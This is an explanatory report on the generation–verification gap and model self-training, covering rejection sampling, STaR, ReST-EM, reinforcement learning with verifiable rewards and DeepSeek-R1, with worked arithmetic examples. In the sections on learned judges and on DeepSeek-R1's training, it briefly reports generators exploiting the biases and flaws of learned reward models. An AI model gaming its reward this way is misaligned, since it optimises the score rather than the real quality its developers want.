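# The generation–verification gap and model self-improvement

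## How a model can be trained on its own outputs

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, then refine it using worked examples, ratings or rewards. People supply much of the material for this refinement by writing examples, comparing answers or providing correct solutions. Self-training replaces some of that human material with the model's own outputs. Developers sample many answers from the model, filter them, and train the model on the ones that remain.

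The generation–verification gap is the amount by which the filtering raises average quality before any training. A common claim is that self-training works only to the extent that a model judges answers better than it produces them, and that progress stops once training has used up this advantage. The claim also matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Parts of this process already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an essay in which the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while people still chose the research directions. If the claim about self-training is right, the ability to judge such work may limit the process sooner than the ability to do it.

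### One prompt, many answers

A model does not hold one fixed answer to each question. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. For example, suppose a small model is asked to compute 17 × 24, which is 408, and answers correctly in 40% of attempts (the percentages here are made up). In another 20%, it finds both partial products, 340 and 68, but forgets a carry when adding them and gets 308. In the remaining 40%, it gets a partial product wrong and ends on some other number.

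Researchers measure this spread with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so five attempts at 17 × 24 include the right answer 92% of the time. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses pass@k to measure a model's coverage, the range of problems it can solve at all. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers picked from the n without replacement include a correct one. *LUMOS* (2026) gives the formula for this chance as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

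Average accuracy can hide large differences between easy and hard problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on logic puzzles about groups of people. Its average accuracy was 31.0%, but it scored 62.0% on puzzles with two or three people and 10.3% on puzzles with six to eight. Ten attempts at one of the large puzzles would contain about one right answer on average, so a filter would have little to keep. Self-training is easiest on puzzles the model already solves often but not reliably.

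### What training does to the probabilities

Fine-tuning is continued training on a chosen set of texts. Each step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the chosen texts more likely. Because probabilities sum to one, other texts become less likely. In rejection sampling, developers draw many answers from the model, keep those that a verifier accepts, and fine-tune the model on them. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts answers, such as a program, an answer key, another model, or the same model with a different instruction.

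Reinforcement learning works from a reward instead of a fixed set of texts. The model produces an answer, a verifier turns it into a number, and training raises the probability of answers that earned a high number. When an external check such as an answer key or an executed program computes the number, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, it is a verifiable reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the exact solution of this penalised problem:

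new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for 408, 0 for everything else and β = 1, the odds of the right answer grow by a factor of 2.7, and the model's accuracy rises from 40% to 64%. With β = 0.5, it reaches 83%.

Rejection sampling fits the same pattern. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe both methods as a reweighting. The verifier's score determines a weight for each answer, and the old distribution is multiplied by these weights to give the new one. For rejection sampling, the weight is 1 or 0. An answer with zero probability therefore stays at zero, however good the verifier is. Real training differs from the formula because all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one problem changes the answers to others. Developers want this spillover, since a model that has only memorised the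 answer to 17 × 24 is of little use.

### The loop

Self-training has four steps: generate, verify, update, and repeat. Chen and colleagues describe similar steps in STaR, the 2022 recipe at the core of the method: sample chains of reasoning, keep those that reach correct answers, fine-tune on them, and repeat. The steps look like this on the multiplication problem.

1. **Generate.** The model produces ten answers. Four are 408, two are 308, and four are other wrong numbers.
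2. **Verify.** Suppose the verifier checks the partial products and overlooks the final addition. It rejects the four scattered errors and accepts the other six answers. The share of correct answers rises from 40% to 67%, a gap of 27 percentage points.
3. **Update.** Developers fine-tune the model on the six accepted answers. If training copies their distribution exactly, the model now answers 408 two times in three and 308 one time in three.
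4. **Repeat.** The new batch contains only 408 and 308. The verifier accepts everything, the filter removes nothing, and the next model is the same as the last.

The loop has reached saturation, the point at which further rounds bring no measurable gain. The verifier is as good as it was at the start, but the model no longer makes the errors that the verifier can catch. An answer key would have rejected 308 in the first round and, again assuming perfect copying, taken the model to 100% on this problem.

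### Two strengths of the claim

In its strong form, the claim is that a model improves itself only if it judges outputs better than it produces them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* that prior work required verifiers "strictly stronger than the generator", but that newer work has found a use for fairly weak ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes research on self-improvement as implicitly assuming that models are better at verification than generation, and cites a study in which models appeared to produce better than they could judge.

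The strong form is false if taken literally as a comparison of two accuracy rates. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly but, as a judge, gives the right verdict only 60% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike. Filtering by its verdicts keeps 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of every 100, so 93% of the kept answers are correct, up from 90%. Song and colleagues state that the general condition for improvement is that the weights the verifier assigns to answers correlate positively with their true quality on each prompt.

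A defender of the strong form can answer that "judges better" never meant a comparison of verdicts with answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, comparing the accuracy of one sampled answer with the accuracy of the answer a verifier picks from several. On this reading the claim survives, but it means little more than that a filter helps when the filtered answers are better. Whether the advantage runs out, and whether a model can improve by some route other than filtering, remain to be tested.

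In the weak form, the quality of the judge limits each round's gain. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) allows the verifier to err, as long as the accepted solutions make better training data than unfiltered ones. In its experiments, training on unfiltered self-generated data could make a model worse. The limit follows from Song and colleagues' set-up. If the updated model matches the filtered answers to within some error, the round's gain equals the generation–verification gap to within that error. However, they note that a model may beat its filtered data simply by learning the answer format that a benchmark expects.

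*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) calculates how much an imperfect judge reduces the gain in the simplest case, where the judge picks the best of N answers and no training follows. If true quality and the judge's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected gain is ρ times that of a perfect judge, so a correlation of 0.5 gives half the gain. This formula did not hold outside that idealised case. In a synthetic programming task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect judge's result at N = 4,096, while real language models with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 at N = 32. The only result that held in every test was that better judges gained more quality from extra samples. The paper is a small proof-of-concept preprint, and it supports the direction of the weak form but not any particular rate.

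Models trained on their own outputs in either form score higher, which is puzzling. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. Huang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on its own outputs should therefore learn nothing it did not already contain. The later discussion of whether self-training adds ability or only reliability explains why scores still rise.

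### Kinds of verifier, from most to least reliable

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on self-improving AI and ranked the signals that such systems learn from.

Formal proof checkers are the most reliable verifiers. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can train on its own accepted proofs for any number of rounds without learning from an invalid one. However, the checker does not check whether the formal statement captures the intended question, and most questions have no formal statement.

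Program execution comes next. Software runs the candidate program against tests, so the result is hard to influence with persuasive text, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested case.

The survey doesn't rank answer keys separately, but discusses them together with pass/fail tests as signals about results. They belong near program execution. A key shows whether the final answer is right but not whether the reasoning is, so a lucky guess passes. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing a key. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and that a key or a good set of tests makes checking trivial because someone has done the work beforehand.

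Learned judges are models that score answers, either because they were trained on human ratings or because they were simply instructed to. Unlike proof checkers, they can grade essays. But they have biases, for instance towards longer answers, and training a generator against them tends to exploit these biases. Reddy M and Karmakar show the effect in a toy setting with short arithmetic programs. When they picked the best of 2,048 candidates by running them, average quality rose from 0.08 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a shallow learned judge picked instead, its scores kept rising with more candidates, but true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10. In a richer version of the task, quality levelled off instead of falling.

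The last signal is the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to an answer or by the agreement among its repeated attempts. This signal is available for any question with almost no extra work, but among wrong answers it gives the highest reward to those the model is most confident in.

Chen and colleagues observe that, across the papers, demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the verifier ranks higher in this order. They call this "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law. Caution is warranted because one annotator classified the papers, 74% of them date from 2026, and company laboratories publish only part of their work. The ranking also overlaps with subject matter. Proof checkers and tests exist in mathematics and programming, and the survey suggests that easy checking may itself draw researchers to those fields, so the pattern alone cannot separate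 the effect of a good verifier from that of a favourable field. A sound verifier also does not guarantee progress. In one case in the survey, a model was trained on a truly verifiable reward for code, and its performance first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero.

Wei goes further with what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so the sample contains few cases that could refute the law.

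### Closed loops and external checks

A closed loop is self-training in which only the model evaluates its outputs. An external check is a signal of correctness from outside the model, such as a known answer, an executed program or a proof checker. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for any loop that runs without human review. Their definition includes a system that learns from a proof checker without human review, which this report treats as externally checked.

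Training against an answer key and training in a closed loop need separate treatment because they differ in what enters the model. Each verdict from an answer key brings in up to one bit of information that the model did not supply, so there is no puzzle about where the new information comes from. In a closed loop, no such information comes in, and the judge tends to share the generator's faults. A model that fails to carry when it multiplies may well fail to carry when it checks. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) argues that when one model both generates and verifies, both steps inherit the same noise, and that outside structure is a practical way to get a cleaner verdict.

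Qi and colleagues compared training a model on its own verdicts with training it on verdicts from correct solutions. In their puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who does which. In the closed version, the model produced answers, judged each one repeatedly, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. In the other version, the verdicts came from the correct solutions. Gemma 3 4B started at 31.0% accuracy. The best closed variant, which went from easy puzzles to hard ones, reached 44.8%, and training with the correct solutions reached 53.3%. The closed loop therefore achieved about three fifths of the gain from using the correct solutions. The larger 12B model reached 52.8% with closed training, after a demanding procedure of repeated criticism and revision, and 53.6% with the correct solutions. The 1B model improved only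 from 7.8% to 8.4% in a single closed round. These results cover one family of puzzles, and on broader reasoning benchmarks the closed loops brought modest gains and sometimes losses.

STaR provides evidence about models that learn from their own reasoning when their final answers are checked against an answer key, but little about models that learn from their own judgement. Writers on self-improvement often cite it for both.

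Some training loops are only partly closed to outside information. A judge trained on human ratings brings in outside information, but only what those ratings contained when its training ended. Feng and colleagues had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and used the last answer as the reference for training, without any known correct solutions. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. Each model learned partly from the other two, so it received information from outside itself, although the group as a whole did not.

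## Measuring the gap between judging and producing

Song and colleagues measure the generation–verification gap before any training, because fine-tuning can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the judge, such as a change in answer length or format.

### Defining the gap

Let J(f) stand for the average quality of the answers that a model f gives over a set of prompts. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is the model's accuracy. The generation–verification gap is the difference in quality between f and the model that results from reweighting f's answers by the scores of a verifier g:

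gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In a closed loop, f and g are the same model. With rejection sampling, the first term is the accuracy of the answers that pass the filter.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

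relative gap = average over prompts of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

On a single prompt, a rise from 40% to 70% and a rise from 90% to 95% both give a relative gap of 50%.

A round of self-training has to meet three conditions. The model's answers to a prompt must vary in quality, so a model that always gives its single most probable answer leaves nothing to filter. The verifier's scores must carry information about that quality, which is what the gap measures. The updated model must also reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. If its accuracy differs from theirs by at most ε, then

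J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

With a gap of 27 points and an ε of 5 points, the model gains between 22 and 32 points, so the cap on a round's gain is tighter when the trained model matches its filtered data more closely. Song and colleagues say a model might beat its filtered data through a real gain in reasoning, for example if learning easy problems helped it with harder ones that need the same skills, but in their experiments they saw only the formatting effect.

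### When filtering helps

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 36 right and 18 wrong answers pass. Accuracy after filtering is 36/54, or 67%, so the gap is 27 points and the relative gap is 44%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. If the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

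odds of a right answer after filtering = odds before × a/b

Here the odds start at 2 to 3, a/b is 3, and the new odds are 2 to 1. Filtering helps whenever a is greater than b, whatever the generator's accuracy. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this is the same as Song and colleagues' positive-correlation condition.

The verifier's overall accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, can lead to the opposite conclusion. The table shows the example above and two others.

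| Generator's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are correct | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 67% |
| 90% | 60% | 30% | 61% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 74% | 20% |

The generator with 90% accuracy again gains from a judge less accurate than itself, this time by almost 5 points. The generator with 20% accuracy gains nothing from a judge that is right 74% of the time, because that judge rejects 90% of answers regardless of whether they are right. It reaches 74% only because most of the answers are wrong.

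*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the gap as the premise that a model verifies strictly better than it generates, and objects that this premise does not hold universally. The objection is sound, but Song and colleagues' definition does not require the premise. Even a judge that scores wrong answers higher than right ones would be useful if its users knew this, because they could reverse the weights its scores give to answers. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of labeled answers is enough to detect the problem. Those labels would be an external check, so a closed loop could not make the correction.

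Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also found that the accuracy of verdicts is a poor guide to how much a verifier helps. They propose measuring verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. To test it, they paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers and drew up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted the improvement in accuracy well.

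However, their measure can overstate a judge's value because it pools the answers to all questions. For example, if a generator always gets one question right and another wrong, and a judge accepts every answer to the first and half the answers to the second, then two thirds of the accepted answers are right, compared with half of all answers. But filtering cannot improve the generator's answer to either question. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by reweighting answers within each prompt.

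If a and b stayed constant, the generator that went from 40% to 67% would reach 86% in a second round and 95% in a third. In Song and colleagues' repeated-round experiment, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, so the rates evidently change.

### One round on school mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have had pre-training but no later refinement. They chose base models because the refinement of recent models may already include some self-improvement. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers and then judged each answer once.

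They elicited the judgements in several ways. In the multiple-choice method, the score was the probability the model assigned to "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In other methods, the model wrote a short assessment ending in a yes-or-no verdict or a mark from 1 to 10, or compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

The gaps were much smaller than in the worked example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, filtering by written yes-or-no verdicts added between 1.1 and 4.1 points for all but three models. No method added more than 7.8 points for any model. These figures may be slightly too high, because Song and colleagues report results at the score thresholds that worked best, and finding those thresholds requires an answer key.

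The three exceptions were Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, whose gaps with the same method were within about 0.2 points of zero. Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and that self-improvement requires a minimum level of reasoning and instruction-following ability. Their full results only partly support this. Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits the conclusion, with gaps between −3.7 and 0.4 points across all methods. But whether Qwen-2 0.5B has a gap depends on the method. It gained 4.6 points when the filter kept the 30% of answers to each question that scored highest by the multiple-choice method, and lost 6.6 points when the filter applied a fixed cut-off of 0.8 to every question.

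Qi and colleagues also propose a capability threshold. In their logic puzzles, Gemma 3 1B rejected too many right answers and often made right solutions wrong when it revised them. But they cite other work in which models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did improve, and suggest that the outcome may depend heavily on the subject and the model family. A threshold may well exist, but no one has linked it to a particular model size.

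The best-known result in Song and colleagues' study is that the relative gap grows with pre-training compute. When models rated answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap in the Qwen-1.5 family rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend. It rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 points between the 4-billion and 72-billion models, while accuracy rose from 50% to 75%. Much of the growth in the relative gap therefore comes from the shrinking room for improvement. The growth may still reflect better judging, since a stronger model's errors should be harder to catch, but it does not mean that larger models gain more points from a round. The trend was also absent in two of the three families of refined models in the study.

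The measured gap depends on the verification method as well as the model. Verdicts from different methods correlated only weakly, so Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed several methods' filters. For Qwen-2 72B, single methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and three methods together gave 3.7. A gap of zero may therefore mean only that one method has stopped working.

### A puzzle that is easy to check

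In a 4-by-4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a finished grid means inspecting these twelve groups and comparing the grid with the starting digits. Solving a puzzle requires search, and no known method stays fast as the grid grows. If verification were easier for a model wherever it is easier in theory, Sudoku should show a large gap between verifying and solving at every model size.

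Song and colleagues tested models on 288 such puzzles, with written reasoning for both solving and checking. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 points, roughly tripling its accuracy. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to about 7%. The smaller Qwen-2 models stayed within 0.1 points of zero. Large models did not always gain from filtering either. Llama-3 70B lost accuracy, and Llama-2 70B fell from 0.86% to zero.

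Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics during pre-training but little checked Sudoku, so smaller models cannot apply the rules reliably even when the prompt lists them. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a checking procedure that takes little computation produces a gap only if the model can carry it out.

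### Changing the generator or the verifier

To separate the two roles, Song and colleagues also had models of different sizes check one another's answers. With the other model held fixed, a larger verifier widened the gap and a larger generator narrowed it. The gap was not always positive when a small model checked a larger one.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the acceptance rates behind this pattern for 15 models, each used as both generator and verifier on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct answers, whichever model had written them. Their acceptance of wrong answers depended far more on the generator. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

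The effect on the gap is large. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from both generators (an illustrative figure) and each generator is right 40% of the time. Filtering would raise accuracy to 66% for the weaker generator but only 43% for the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

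Their results also show why the ability to judge answers depends on the ability to produce them. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the answer they were judging. On hard problems their own solutions were wrong more often, which led them to reject correct answers. The verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, made little difference on the hardest problems, where neither verifier added much. A verifier that works by solving the problem again helps mainly on problems it can already solve.

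A verifier also helps less when it shares the generator's faults. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when the verifier was another model of the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers.

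Qwen3 and the DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with scale seems to conflict with this, but they studied older base models, and Lu and colleagues also found some gain in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a keyword search across four families that differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a small gap does not imply that a model is a poor judge, because it may already have checked its work while producing the answer, leaving little for a separate round to add.

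### Do models recognise facts that they cannot recall?

Trivia questions are a harder case for self-training because no procedure can check the answers. Song and colleagues expected a model that did not know a fact to be no better at recognising it, and tested this on 3,610 questions. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41% correctly, and filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. The same held for all the other families, and some models lost accuracy. One weakness is that the test used only the multiple-choice method, which had given erratic results on mathematics.

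*The Future of Facts* challenges the reasoning behind this result. In its main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models on ten sentences about each of 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was correct. All the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and in most of them the gap closed with further training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

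OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar sequence when tested on real stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor recognise facts with little coverage. With more coverage they could recognise a fact, and with the most coverage they could do both. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

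The study did not test whether GPT 5.4 rejects its own wrong answers as reliably as it rejected the researchers' wrong scores. If it does, filtering would raise its accuracy on these games from 50% to 87%. The researchers made the wrong scores by changing the real ones by up to 10 points, but in a closed loop the wrong answers would be ones that the model itself finds plausible. The study's own data suggest that plausible errors are harder to reject. When asked which song held a certain position in the American music charts in a given week, models more often accepted a wrong song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week. After the researchers trained models on an invented new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both, so their judgments could not be used to filter out the old one.

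The study also uses "gap" for a different quantity, the accuracy of a model's verdicts minus the accuracy of its answers. It reports a gap of 39 points for GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family. This model gave almost no right answers, and when judging proposed answers it accepted 49% of the right ones and 71% of the wrong ones. Filtering with such a judge would remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The study defines a corrected score that subtracts what blind guessing would achieve, but the reported gap does not use it.

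*The Future of Facts* tries to reconcile the two studies by suggesting that Song and colleagues saw no gap because their models had already had enough exposure to the facts for recall to catch up with recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the models' failure on most of the questions. The explanation could hold if each model knew some answers thoroughly and others not at all, but then its repeated answers to any one question would hardly vary, and a filter would have nothing to choose between. Filtering is also of little use when a model can recognise a fact but almost never produces it, because the right answer does not turn up among the samples. Recognition can therefore raise a model's accuracy through filtering only for facts that it recalls some of the time.

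The 2026 study therefore weakens the explanation for the trivia result more than the result itself. Models can recognise facts that they fail to recall, but nobody has shown that they can use this to improve their own answers. Lu and colleagues, who used written verdicts instead of multiple-choice scores, also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics, logic and Sudoku. Recognition is more useful when the candidate answers come from outside the model. In an example from *The Future of Facts*, two people disagree about the score of a 2013 game, and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 to check both scores, it should accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

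## Fine-tuning on answers checked against a key

In many of the best-known successes of self-training, the model only produces answers, and an answer key or a set of tests, rather than the model's own judgement, determines which ones to keep.

### STaR and the answer as a hint

In 2022, a developer who wanted a model to reason step by step could pay people to write thousands of worked solutions, or put a few in the prompt and accept lower accuracy. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, combined a few worked examples with a large set of questions whose final answers they already had. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

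1. The model writes one chain of reasoning and a final answer for every question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the final answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new reasoning reaches the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
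4. Developers fine-tune the original pre-trained model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

For example, a model that answered 308 to 17 × 24 because it forgot a carry would see the correct answer, 408, and might write "340 + 68 = 408". Rounds of fine-tuning continue until accuracy stops rising.

The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 72.5% after STaR. When fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, GPT-J scored 60.0%, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-J rose from 3.1% to 10.7% with STaR, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning without reasoning. The GSM8K score is very low by later standards, but STaR more than tripled the model's accuracy without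 new human-written solutions.

### More samples per question

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 answers per training question, compared with STaR's one. They drew these from models in Meta's LLaMA family that they had fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer, and used a Python program to find and discard those with arithmetic errors. For each model, they then kept one solution to each question for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human-written solutions, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model once on the combined set.

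| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy, own solutions added | Right solutions per 100 attempts | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model solved the training questions most often but did not improve. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfit the training questions, so it kept writing the same few solutions. The variety of the solutions seems to have mattered more than their number, because including all the duplicates in training gave about the same accuracy. More attempts helped by adding variety. Three attempts per question raised accuracy by about 2 points, and 100 raised it by 5 to 6 points in the four smaller models. Pooling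 solutions from several models raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%, although a model that learns from other models' solutions is no longer only training itself.

ReST (reinforced self-training), also from 2023, used two loops. As *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes it, the model first writes a large batch of outputs, and developers then fine-tune it on that batch several times, raising the score threshold with each pass. ReST improved machine translation, but its scores came from a learned reward model, so its results are evidence about learned judges.

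In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) replaced the graded score with a mark of right or wrong and called the method ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first reweights the old model's answers as rejection sampling does, and the second fits a new model to the reweighted answers. If the fit is exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of a right answer never falls from one round to the next, though this is guaranteed only for the training problems.

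Singh and colleagues ran the experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems with an answer key, and on the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark with tests. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the base model on them. Accuracy on unseen MATH problems rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own writing.

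On MATH, the largest model scored 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples, so repeating the loop helped more than extra sampling. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Unlike rejection sampling, reinforcement learning can also use wrong answers, by making them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on human-written solutions.

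For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the key or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise, and adds an equally weighted reward for using the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

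Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, with limits on how far one update can move the model. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.9, so each correct answer has a stronger effect when correct answers are rare.

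The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. It wrote new answers every 16 steps, so it learned from answers by a recent version of itself. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which the company had built from the same pre-trained model by conventional fine-tuning, scored 39.2%.

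The starting model may have learned some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models, because web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers they had written. The test questions may also have leaked into that data. To check for leakage, DeepSeek tested the final model, R1, on the 2025 AIME, which took place after training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 contest.

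R1 came from a longer pipeline that included rejection sampling, human-checked examples and learned reward models. Most of this extra work improved performance on tasks without a key. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 87.6%, while their AIME scores differed by only two points. DeepSeek used learned reward models only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward models' flaws. It did not use them for mathematics, programming or logic.

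Later work kept the verifiable reward but changed other parts of training. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, has the model write new endings for them, and trains it on these by reinforcement learning. This beat plain GRPO on coding benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now abbreviated RLVR. Chen and colleagues found 340 papers on models that train on their own data, rewards or teaching signals. Of these, 69% are from 2026, and only some use an answer key.

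### Problems the model never solves

Training against an answer key can only reinforce right answers that the model has already produced. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that their method, STaR, stopped improving once the model solved no new training problems. Without hints, it trained on only 25% of the GSM8K questions. Singh and colleagues obtained at least one right solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems, so the other third contributed nothing. GRPO has the same limit because if all 16 answers sampled for a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

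One way to get right answers to problems the model rarely solves is to draw more samples. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts will include at least one right answer 63% of the time. The method does little for problems far beyond the model's ability, and Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

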